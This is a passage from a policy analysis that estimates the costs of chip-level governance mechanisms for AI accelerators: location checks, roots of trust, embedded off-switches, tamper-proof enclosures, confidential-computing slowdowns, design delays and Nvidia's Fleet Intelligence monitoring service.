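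The proposals that alarm critics are mostly among the more difficult ones. O'Grady cites a January 2024 report from RAND, a US research organisation, that describes offline licensing and a "fixed set" mechanism, which would limit how many other chips, or which types, a chip can communicate with. Both restrict what the chip can do, so they belong at Level 3, and a cost estimate for ping checks does not apply to them.

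Engineers at chip companies draw similar distinctions. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus describes a chip that works out its own location by timing its connections to three public servers. The owner of a private data centre could fool the chip with machines that impersonate those servers. Best proposes authenticating the network traffic and making the measurements part of the chip's start-up, using a security processor that can run full networking software, as he says the ones Rambus sells can. That processor is a substantial addition for a vendor that does not already have one. Landmark schemes avoid this attack because the trusted server does the timing.

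Mike Borza of Synopsys, which supplies chip-design software and IP blocks, considers a more demanding requirement, that a device know its position at every moment. The device would need radio or network hardware that is always on, and someone would have to keep a map of wireless transmitters up to date. Borza expects "huge costs" and thinks determined owners could still defeat the system. His concern about battery life suggests that he has portable devices in mind more than data-centre chips, but his estimate shows how quickly the cost rises when a rule requires continuous location instead of an occasional check.

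Among these engineers, only Erik Wood of Infineon, a German chipmaker, gives a per-chip figure. In 2020 he studied what it would take to add location tracking, with the final programming and testing done in secure rooms at a subcontractor. The work would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, so Infineon relied instead on a cryptographic key that it installs at the factory to prove a chip's origin.

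An extra $3 would hardly matter on an AI accelerator, since the Action Fund's smuggling figures imply a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. But Wood's reasons for the increase included minimum order quantities and a commitment to use the room's full capacity, and those terms would be harder for a vendor with small production runs to meet.

The security objection also depends on the mechanism. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who favours location checks, says that verifying a chip's location does not really add a new way to attack it. He thinks geofencing does, because it creates a power to shut chips down remotely, which its holder might misuse or lose control of.

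In May 2025 Foster wanted one rule to track the location of chips and another to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters noted that the second would be more complex to build. According to Infobae, he now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make each advanced processor verify a licence before it could connect. Foster says that Nvidia can easily meet the current Act, but the new bill would be a Level 3 proposal, and his account of Nvidia's reply is not evidence that the company could easily meet that too.

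Those who think the cost depends on the level generally want research and standards before any strong mandate. CNAS recommends that Commerce reduce the risk for companies that invest in research, and that NIST, the US standards agency, work with industry and international bodies to harmonise security features. The Foundation for American Innovation supports ping checks now but says that tamper-proof hardware probably needs significant further research. This group has interests too, since Rambus and Infineon sell security technology and researchers who recommend more research may benefit from its funding.

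### Where the views part

The parties disagree most directly about hardware. The Action Fund says a location check needs no hardware changes, while O'Grady expects extra components, more power use and some processing overhead, but gives no quantities. The Action Fund is probably right about Level 1 for chips with a protected key. The cost of a universal mandate also depends on how much area a root of trust takes up on an accelerator that lacks one, and whether usage limits slow the main circuits.

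Design time is disputed for the same reason. The six-month estimate does not cover a vendor that has to add a protected key to its chip. The time that vendor would need depends on whether it can buy a finished block and how much work it takes to connect and verify it.

Independent certification gets less attention in the public debate. The trade associations want a review of the technology before Congress requires it, and CSIS suggests that NIST should lead one. The Action Fund regards further study as a delaying tactic. Such a review would happen once for the whole industry, but under a universal mandate the regulator would also have to decide whether an outside laboratory must examine each vendor's chip. Letting vendors certify themselves would make the rule cheaper, but a weak implementation might go unnoticed.

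The arguments on both sides come mainly from large companies or are about them. Supporters cite Nvidia, and the views of a trade body that measures its membership by revenue are weak evidence about startups. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading-edge AI GPU at more than $500 million, so $1 million of firmware would add at most 0.2%. The share would be higher for a startup with a cheaper design.

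Open designs pose a different problem. Some companies build accelerators on RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may implement without a licence fee, and some also publish their designs. If anyone can manufacture or modify a design, the regulator has to decide who holds the signing keys and who is responsible for copies made without the mechanism.

Finally, the parties draw on different precedents. O'Grady cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access mechanism in 1994, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The Action Fund answers that Clipper needed new hardware, was meant to let officials read private communications and relied on secret algorithms, whereas a ping check is a software update that reveals only a location. That answer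 is sound for Level 1 but weaker for Levels 2 to 4, which may need new hardware. GeoComply cites sanctions screening, which involves no chip design.

Two other precedents are closer to a universal mandate because both required many competing vendors to build security functions to an outside specification. FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip or firmware function found in most PCs. Neither is an exact match, since FIPS 140 binds mainly companies that sell to governments, and a TPM works alongside a PC's processor without limiting what the processor computes.

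## Chip area, packaging and performance

The Chip Security Act's first rule effectively excludes new circuits, so the hardware costs in this section are those of a universal mandate. At Levels 2 and 3, the extra silicon would probably add a few dollars to a few tens of dollars to the cost of a large accelerator. At Level 4, slower computation and harder repairs could cost thousands of dollars per chip.

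### What a square millimetre costs

A factory prints many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into dies and discards those that fail. Chip companies rarely publish what they pay, so the example below rests on four assumptions:

- a wafer 300 mm across, made on a recent process, costs $20,000;
- the factory leaves one fatal defect per 1,000 mm² on average, scattered at random;
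- the vendor discards every die that has a defect;
- the die measures either 800 mm², roughly the size of an H100, or 100 mm², which stands in for a startup's smaller chip.

About 65 of the large dies fit on a wafer, and each has a 45% chance (e^(−0.8)) of having no defects, so a wafer yields about 29 good dies at roughly $690 each. If the vendor enlarges the die from 800 to 810 mm², fewer fit on the wafer and more of them fail, which raises the cost of each good die by about $17. Each extra square millimetre therefore costs about $1.70, twice the average for the die.

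About 640 of the small dies fit on a wafer and 90% of them work, so each working die costs about $35. An extra square millimetre adds about 40 cents per die.

These figures scale directly with the wafer price. They are probably somewhat high for large chips, because vendors sell many imperfect dies with the faulty cores switched off. They leave out the vendor's cost of installing and checking keys on the test line. If a test machine costs ten cents a second to run, ten extra seconds per chip would add a dollar.

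### Level 2: the area of a root of trust

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, is one of the few designs with published sizes. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia started the project so that chip companies could build the same block into their own products. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, lists the complete current version at 1,640,145 logic gates. About 62% of the gates are in the cryptographic circuits and the hardware that stores and moves keys.

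Engineers estimate a circuit's area by multiplying its gate count by a standard area per gate, which depends on the manufacturing process. Processes have names such as 28 nm and 7 nm, and a smaller number means denser circuits. *Tessera* (2026), a paper on encrypting AI models in small devices, uses 0.4 µm² per gate at 28 nm. At that rate, Caliptra's logic takes up about 0.66 mm².

The block also needs memory, which the gate count does not appear to include. The CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the project, lists 128 KiB for instructions and 128 KiB for data in the first version, plus 48 KiB of read-only memory. If each bit of rewritable memory takes 0.13 µm² at 28 nm, the two 128 KiB memories add 0.27 mm². With some allowance for wiring, the block's total area is a little over 1 mm². Most AI accelerators use denser processes, so the block would be smaller on them. An engineer on the project told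 SemiAnalysis (*Caliptra*) that the first version took well under 1 mm² on a 7 nm class process.

OpenTitan, an open design for a complete security chip, gives a second measurement. The standalone chip has 128 kB of main memory (Zephyr Project, *OpenTitan Earl Grey*). *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the design to fit inside a larger chip and adds memory to speed up its cryptography. Laid out at 22 nm, this version takes 1.7 mm². It can work without built-in flash memory, key fuses or tamper sensors, which researchers cannot always get, so a commercial version might need more area.

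A cautious estimate for an accelerator is therefore 1 to 1.7 mm². That is 0.1% to 0.2% of an 800 mm² die and adds $1.70 to $2.90 to its cost. On a 100 mm² die it is 1% to 1.7% of the area, but adds only 40 to 70 cents. The share matters more on very small chips. In Ciani and colleagues' 7.28 mm² test chip, the security block takes 23% of the area (they round this to "about 30%").

A root of trust should not slow the accelerator. The CHIPS Alliance specification for Caliptra 2.0 says the block works during start-up and upgrades, so it has no measurable effect on efficiency. To answer location pings, it would occasionally have to produce a signature while the chip is running, but it has its own circuits for signing.

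Some vendors would pay for this block without a mandate. SemiAnalysis understood from engineers that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every compute, networking and storage-controller chip that suppliers sell to their data centres. If the two companies do require it, a universal mandate adds little silicon cost for those suppliers. For vendors that still have to add the block, the engineering work to connect it will probably cost more than the chip area it uses.

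### Level 3: thousands of off-switches

The most detailed silicon estimate for a usage limit comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. A single switch gives an attacker a single target, so he proposes putting thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip. Each one controls a small but essential piece of logic, such as a circuit that adds numbers or routes data, and works as follows:

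1. The block starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip sends to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the logic it controls.

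An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. The chip only checks signatures, so it stores no secret key to steal.

Petrie's transistor estimate starts with the signature checker, which takes about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

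The 9,000 figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a very small, low-power processor that works with 163-bit numbers. Most current systems use 256 bits for this kind of signature, because 163 bits offer much weaker protection. Even at 192 bits, compact processors of a more common type have needed about 12,000 to 23,000 gates. At 23,000 gates each, Petrie's 10,000 blocks would need 920 million transistors, or 1.15% of the H100's total.

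Speed is less of a concern. Checking a signature requires doing the main calculation about twice, and each calculation takes 285,000 clock cycles on Wenger and Hutter's processor. At an assumed one billion cycles per second, a check would take about 0.6 milliseconds, and all the blocks could run their checks at the same time.

A block's share of a chip's transistors can also differ from its share of the area, because density varies across the chip. An H100 averages about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, but many of these are in memory, which packs more tightly than logic. If the security blocks reach only half the average density, 400 million transistors take 8 mm² instead of 4 mm². The costs below apply the wafer example to these cases.

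| Added circuits | Area | Extra cost, 800 mm² die | Extra cost, 100 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust (Level 2) | 1 to 1.7 mm² | $1.70 to $2.90 | $0.40 to $0.70 |
| 10,000 off-switches at average density | 4 mm² | $7 | $1.60 |
| 10,000 off-switches at half density | 8 mm² | $14 | $3.20 |
| The same, with 23,000-gate signature checkers | 18 mm² | $32 | $7.50 |

The blocks in the last row would take up 18% of the startup's die but only about 2% of the large one. A regulator that required a fixed number of blocks per chip would therefore put a much heavier burden on small designs. A small chip could carry fewer blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer to disable.

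Chip-printing machines can expose only about 850 mm² at a time, so a vendor whose design is already near that limit would have to remove something to make room for a governance mechanism. If the vendor removed 1% of the computing circuits and the price fell in proportion, it would lose $400 on a $40,000 chip, far more than the $14 of silicon. The $40,000 price is within the range implied by the Action Fund's smuggling figures.

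Petrie's percentage also leaves out wiring and timing. The chip has to collect a random number from every block and deliver a licence to each one. Ten thousand 128-bit numbers take up 160 kB, while Petrie's figure of about 10 kB corresponds to a chip with fewer than a thousand blocks. Either amount is small, but he acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about what else the chip could send out with this data.

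The effect on timing is harder to estimate. Signals have to get through each stage of a chip's logic within one clock cycle. If a security block is added to a stage that already needs the full cycle, the entire chip may have to run more slowly. Petrie would put the blocks where there is time to spare, but he accepts that thousands of them "could complicate the physical design phase", when engineers place and connect the circuits.

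Testing and lost yield add further costs. A faulty security block can shut down good logic, although the vendor could sometimes switch off the affected part of the chip and sell the rest. The factory has to run every chip before sale, so it would need either valid licences for all the blocks at each test stage or a special test mode, which an attacker might find. Nobody has measured these effects, since Ansari's survey found no working prototype of such on-chip mechanisms.

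Petrie also suggests mixing in blocks that use other methods, so that one flaw does not unlock the whole chip. One version uses AES, a standard encryption method. He says an AES core protected against side-channel attacks, which recover keys from clues such as power use, occupies 20 µm² at 40 nm, citing *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018).

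The 20 µm² figure is almost certainly wrong. At 40 nm, that area has room for about 25 gates, too few even to store the data AES works on. Lan, at Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, reports a very compact 40 nm AES circuit that occupies 1,800 µm². That is 90 times as large, and side-channel protection generally adds more area.

Petrie's conclusion that the AES blocks would be small still looks reasonable. Ten thousand circuits of Lan's size would cover 18 mm² at 40 nm. If a 4 nm process packs logic at least ten times as densely, which is a cautious assumption, they would take less than 2 mm². Adding protection and key storage would bring the total to several times that.

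Another of his variants uses no cryptography, only secret bits that the vendor writes permanently into each block. Each block needs 10,000 bits, so a chip with 10,000 such blocks would need 100 million. The vendor would have to write all of them before sale and send a copy to the licence issuer, which would add time on the test line.

Adapting accelerators' existing performance counters is the cheapest of the on-chip approaches Ansari compares, but he rates it the weakest against a determined attacker.

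### Level 4: a processor between the chip and its data

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design, FlexHEG, that puts most of the security in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" checks the data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator against a set of rules. It could sign a statement that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation, or block a run that broke a rule.

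In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. If the processor took the same share of an 800 mm² die, it would need about 4 mm², or $7 of silicon in the wafer example. It could also be a separate chip on the same package, or part of the network card.

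The processor also has to encrypt data that leaves the enclosure. Based on about 75 simple operations per byte, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the links between GPUs would use about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory would use about 11%.

Dedicated circuits would be much cheaper. *Tessera* estimates that an AES circuit able to encrypt 22.4 GB per second takes 0.04 mm² at 28 nm. An H100 exchanges up to 900 GB per second with other GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink connections, so it would need about 40 such circuits, or 1.6 mm². Its memory traffic of about 3,000 GB per second would need about 134, or 5.4 mm². At *Tessera*'s assumed energy use, both sets of circuits together would draw about 16 watts. These projections leave out the circuits that detect altered data, but they suggest that encryption alone would not make a guarantee processor expensive.

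The added delay is more uncertain. Petrie and Aarne note that the requirements become stricter the closer the processor is to the accelerator. At the network card, it would handle roughly 100 GB per second, but only of traffic between servers. Between the accelerator and its memory, it would have to keep up with thirty times as much data. Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much performance would suffer if all of a chip's traffic passed through such a processor.

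### The nearest measurements

The closest available evidence comes from confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data as it moves between the processor, the GPUs and their memory so that the data centre's operator cannot read it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each task on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, once with the protection on and once with it off. They work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

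Protection reduced the speed of answering requests by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard, unadjusted software. It reduced training speed on all eight GPUs by 10% to 13%, a loss attributed entirely to encrypted traffic between the chips.

The GPUs calculated almost as fast with protection as without it. The delay came from communication, including the commands that tell a GPU to start a task. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test that sent 181 commands one at a time for each step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Combining the commands into one package reduced this to 1.04 times.

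Losses are larger on older hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests on a single H100 took about 21% longer with one language model and 27% to 30% longer with another. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that better software might recover part of that loss, though the two papers used different models and set-ups.

These figures do not apply to Level 2, because an accelerator can sign a report about itself without encrypting its traffic. They are an imperfect guide to Level 4. A guarantee processor would have to inspect the data as well as encrypt it, which could make it slower. But part of the loss on the B200 occurs because a single core of the server's main processor encrypts the data for each GPU, at about 10 GB per second, and dedicated circuits could do that faster.

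Even small performance losses cost more than the added silicon. For a buyer who pays $40,000 for an accelerator, a 3% slowdown costs about $1,200, and the slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured in training costs $4,000 to $5,200. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if they needed it to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong support from the top. The training slowdown would be more than twice the 5% they might accept to satisfy regulations.

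### The enclosure, cooling and repair

A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to let it out of the enclosure. One is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well. The other is to enclose the cooler too, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls. They suggest filling the air openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct path inside. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

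Larger enclosures are easier to design because they can match standard server trays or racks. But never opening a sealed enclosure is better for security, so one broken accelerator can affect all the others inside. If 3% of accelerators fail each year, an enclosure with eight would have a 22% chance of at least one failure in its first year, and one with 72 would have an 89% chance.

Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives do with spare memory. At $40,000 each, one spare for every eight working accelerators would add $5,000 to the cost of each working one. They expect spares to be easier to use when all accelerators connect through central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where one failed device disrupts the routes between the others.

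False alarms could also be expensive, because the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently when it detects a break-in. Just wiping its keys wouldn't enforce limits on future use. The enclosure could disable it with, for example, a burst of excess voltage, tiny fuses spread through the chip, or a material that burns the chip's surface. The sensors also need a battery to keep working when the power is off. If one accelerator in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 of them would lose 100, worth $4 million, or $40 a year for every accelerator it owns.

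The accelerator would also depend on the processor's software. FlexHEG's designers suggest that this software could block the accelerator unless it receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would have to complete 400,000 updates a year to keep them all running.

A weaker version would avoid some of these costs. If the aim is only to verify how owners use their accelerators, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure need only show that someone has opened it. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and seals and cameras like those inspectors use for nuclear materials might be enough. It could not stop an owner willing to break the seal openly, and someone would have to pay for the inspections.

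## Design work and delay to market

The silicon for a root of trust costs a few dollars per chip, but the vendor also has to pay engineers to fit it into the design, and the chip may reach the market later. Both depend on the level of the mechanism and on how far the design has progressed when the vendor learns of the rule. If a chip already holds a protected key, its vendor could probably meet a Level 1 rule with some months of software work that delays nothing else. If a vendor learns of a Level 2 rule shortly before tape-out, its chip could be delayed by most of a year. Level 3 mechanisms need years of development before anyone can sell them.

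### The engineering work

A vendor that has to add a root of trust to its accelerator can license a finished block or use Caliptra rather than invent its own cryptography, but its engineers still have to settle what the rule requires the block to measure. A large accelerator contains several small processors that manage power, memory and communication, each with its own firmware. A report on the main firmware alone is easier to build than a report on all of it, but an attacker could hide altered code in the firmware it omits. If the regulator's wording is vague, the vendor has to guess which version will pass.

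Caliptra also depends on parts that the rest of the chip has to supply. Each chip needs its own secret, a source of random numbers and a small memory that the factory can write only once. PUFsecurity (2026) sells these parts in a package that it says it has already validated with Caliptra. It claims that the package significantly shortens the path to mass production, but its announcement doesn't give the number of months saved or a price. The company lists server management chips, memory makers' security systems and networking chips as using its technology, but no AI accelerators.

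Verification work grows with both the number of processors and the number of ways the chip can start, because the root of trust must hold back each processor until it has checked that processor's firmware. With eight processors and five ways of starting, such as powering on, waking from sleep and recovering from an error, engineers have 40 sequences to test. They must also consider what happens if an attacker interrupts one of them. A fault in this logic can stop the whole chip from starting, and under a mandate the vendor could not switch the feature off and sell the chip anyway.

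On the test line, the vendor has to read the public key out of each chip, sign a certificate for it and record it. The computer that signs the certificates must be secure enough that nobody can use it to certify a fake chip, and reliable, because the line stops when it fails. A vendor that adds a second test site has to set all of this up again.

Firmware updates create work long after launch. Nvidia generates new reference measurements each time it builds a new version of the firmware that starts its GPUs. If a vendor released an update without them, honest customers' chips would fail attestation.

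A location check also needs servers, and it works only once a chip is running. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing-based checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The vendor would still need delivery records until the customer switches the chip on, which can take months if the data centre is not ready.

No vendor has published how many people this work takes. If 15 engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, can integrate and verify a purchased block, set up the keys and write the firmware in one year, the work would cost $4.5 million. If the vendor sells the chip for two years and each chip stays in use for three, the firmware and servers need maintenance for five years, and five engineers would cost another $7.5 million. The total of $12 million is more than 80 times the cost of the added silicon in 50,000 large chips, at the $2.90 per chip estimated above.

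### Against the cost of a whole design

Estimates of what it costs to design a leading-edge chip vary widely. In 2018, the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated about $540 million for a chip on a 5 nm process, close to the CSIS figure of more than $500 million for an AI GPU. A later IBS estimate for the same process was a little over $400 million. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC in March 2024 that the company had spent about $10 billion on research and development for its Blackwell generation.

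The estimates differ in large part because they count different things. The IBS totals include software and prototypes as well as the circuits, while Huang's figure covers a whole product generation, including technology that Nvidia can reuse. A company that reuses most of an earlier chip, or licenses more of its blocks, can spend far less than any of these estimates.

Against a $500 million design, the $12 million for a root of trust is an extra 2.4%. Against $10 billion it is about 0.1%.

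Level 3 is much harder to price because nobody has built it into an accelerator. If 100 engineers worked on a usage limit for 18 months to four years (the range in a published estimate discussed below), they would cost $45 million to $120 million, or 9% to 24% of a $500 million design. The number of engineers is a guess, but even a team half that size would cost several times as much as the Level 2 work.

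No vendor or government agency appears to have published a full estimate of the engineering, silicon, server and delay costs of a universal mandate. The IAPS figure covers a software location check, and the Congressional Budget Office counted the government's costs and a small part of the private ones. The Georgetown study of location checks introduced in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is about enforcing export controls, so it does not cover usage limits or chips that stay in the United States.

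### Published timelines

The broadest comparison of readiness is the survey by Ansari, which rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The scale is a simplified version of technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system in regular use:

- currently deployable (levels 7 to 9): a production system or working prototype exists;
- near-term (levels 4 to 6): the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research;
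- requires R&D (levels 2 and 3): it is technically plausible but has no working prototype;
- speculative (level 1): nobody has set out a clear way to build it.

Each rating reflects the most advanced public example, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings therefore show whether anyone has built a mechanism, but they don't measure how long a particular vendor would need.

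Some of the mechanisms closest to deployment need no work from chip vendors. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage records and coarse monitoring of a data centre's power use as deployable now. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. An on-chip meter that counts calculations still requires R&D.

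Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of that harder kind. Deploying them widely enough would take another four years, because owners replace their chips gradually. If development started in January 2027, the first products would be ready between July 2028 and January 2031, and deployment would be widespread between July 2032 and January 2035.

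The estimate is for leading firms, so a company without a root of trust to build on would presumably take longer.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify an agreement on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would place less of the work on the accelerator by installing separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. States would also build a shared data centre that all of them had checked. Engineers could design the verification hardware without delaying any accelerator's tape-out, but it would not satisfy a mandate that requires the mechanism to be in the accelerator itself.

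| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, cited by Transformer | Location tracking on chips that already have a key | As little as six months |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Ping checks and the servers for them | About one year |
| Critics cited by CSIS | Major changes to a chip's design and manufacture | Two to three years |
| Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari | Meters and usage limits on the chip | 18 months to four years, then four more to deploy |
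| Harack and colleagues | Verifying rules on data-centre computations | About five years |

All of these are forecasts. Nvidia's own software is the nearest thing to a test of the shortest ones.

### What Nvidia has said and built

Representative Foster said that in private talks, Nvidia staff responded to the Chip Security Act's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The remark includes no estimate of time or cost, and it is unclear which measure the staff meant, since the bill does not require pings.

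Former congressional staffers told Semafor the opposite, that in 2025 Nvidia had called the requirement to locate its chips impossible to meet, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The company reportedly said that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that owners could easily fake the result. One former staffer said the committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices. These accounts are also one-sided, and the staffers are anonymous. Both versions could be accurate if Nvidia's view changed as the bill became more flexible, or if its lobbyists and engineers gave different answers.

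Nvidia's product is firmer evidence than either account. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing an optional service for monitoring GPUs, which became Fleet Intelligence. The service has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The release came about five months after the announcement, though the engineers must have started earlier.

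The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can see their GPUs grouped into "compute zones", which are sets of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service also checks the GPU's signed firmware measurements, daily or on request.

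The service has several limits as a governance mechanism:

- Nvidia does not support attestation in Fleet Intelligence for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.
- The company's technical post describes no timing of replies, which attestation would need in order to show where a GPU is.
- The agent can only read data, so Nvidia cannot use it to disable a GPU or change how it behaves, as Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains.
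- Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The same Tom's Hardware article mentions an earlier report that Nvidia's tracking software used network delays to estimate a GPU's location. The released version may therefore do more than the technical post describes. But TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

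On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", foreign companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. They would use the service to show US export officials which GPUs they have and where. The announcement does not mention other foreign buyers, such as universities or banks that run their own GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, no penalties for companies that refuse.

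Before the requirement, Jacobs expected the service to do little against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. The new rule partly addresses that problem, but the service still monitors only slightly more than 100,000 GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

The episode supports the claim that a large vendor can release Level 1 monitoring within a year. It is weak evidence about how long other vendors would need, because Nvidia started with its own monitoring tools, its own attestation service, and experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free to its customers and has not published what it spent.

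### When the rule arrives

The delay from a mechanism that needs new circuits depends on when the vendor starts work on it. The table below assumes that an accelerator takes 30 months from specification to sale, with tape-out at the end of month 20 and the first chips back from the factory in month 24. It also assumes that new circuits must be complete before tape-out. The work is assumed to take a year for Level 2, as estimated above, and 18 months to four years for Level 3, the range Aarne and colleagues allow. Level 1 takes six months on a chip that already holds a key, and the vendor can finish it at any time before sale.

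| Month when work starts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, during specification | No delay | No delay | 1 to 31 months |
| 12, during circuit design | No delay | 4 months | 10 to 40 months |
| 19, just before tape-out | No delay | 11 months | 17 to 47 months |
| 24, first chips back | No delay | 16 months | 22 to 52 months |

The Level 2 requirement and the engineering work are the same in every row. Starting in month 12 instead of month 3 increases the delay to market from zero to four months. A larger team could recover only some of that time, because engineers cannot verify the block thoroughly until they have connected it to the rest of the chip.

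The Level 3 delays are longer than many products stay on sale. A vendor facing a three-year delay would cancel the chip or, if the rule allowed, sell it unchanged and put the mechanism in a later generation. Independent certification, if required, would add to these delays.

A vendor might have one chip in specification, another about to go to the factory and a third already on sale, and several rows of the table would then apply at once. The same security engineers would have to work on all three, so the delays would be longer than those in the table unless the company hired more people or released the product closest to market without the mechanisms.

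### A product that ships six months late

A hypothetical vendor expects to sell 50,000 accelerators over two years, before its next generation replaces them. Each sells for $20,000 and costs $8,000 to manufacture, so the vendor expects a gross profit of $600 million, which has to cover design and all other expenses. If a rule delays the launch by six months but the next generation still arrives on schedule, the vendor's loss depends on how buyers respond.

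| Buyers' behaviour | Chips sold | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| They wait, and the factory can catch up | 50,000 | About $15 million, from later payment |
| They buy the same number each month | 37,500 | $150 million |
| Their demand peaks after one year, then falls | 18,750 | $375 million |

In the first case, the vendor sells all 50,000 chips in the remaining 18 months, so it needs a third more chips from the factory each month. Customers pay three months later on average, which costs the vendor about $15 million at a 10% annual cost of capital. This could happen when accelerators are scarce, but factory capacity tends to be scarce then too.

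In the second case, the vendor loses a quarter of its sales. The $150 million is $3,000 for every chip it had planned to sell, about a thousand times the cost of the silicon for a root of trust.

In the third case, planned monthly sales climb steadily for a year and then fall steadily to zero over the next year. If a vendor starts six months late, its sales grow at the planned rate for only six months, peak at half the planned level, and then decline with the market. Its total sales are 37.5% of the plan. Markets are rarely so regular, but many products do sell best in the middle of their lives. Customers may also have adapted their software to a rival's chip by the time a late vendor starts selling.

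A delay may also add to the vendor's staff costs. If 200 engineers are still working on the launch and cannot move to the next chip, six more months of their time costs $30 million.

Under the steady-sales assumption, each month of delay costs $25 million, so the four-month delay in the table of starting dates would cost $100 million and the 11-month delay $275 million. The engineering to add the root of trust would cost about $12 million in either case.

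These calculations assume that only one vendor is late. A universal mandate would delay vendors by different amounts. A Level 2 rule would hardly delay Nvidia, whose data-centre GPUs already have a root of trust, and some sales would move to Nvidia from any competitor that had to stop and add one. If a mandate delayed every vendor equally, none would lose customers to a rival. Much of the loss would then fall on buyers, who would keep buying older chips while they waited for faster ones.

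A regulator could avoid most of the delay by applying the rule only to designs that vendors begin after it is published. On a 30-month schedule, the first new designs that comply with a Level 2 rule published in January 2027 would be ready around July 2029. Vendors would still pay for the engineering, but they could start it during specification. The Chip Security Act avoids the delay by applying its one-year deadline only to techniques that are already feasible.

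Giving vendors long notice would mean that every chip sold in the meantime lacked the mechanism, and those chips might run for years. Ansari also warns that governments can impose hardware rules effectively only while a few manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may be over by the time the harder mechanisms are developed. A regulator that waited until the Level 3 work fitted comfortably into vendors' schedules might no longer be able to impose the rules on all of them.

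## Security certification and the record of FIPS 140

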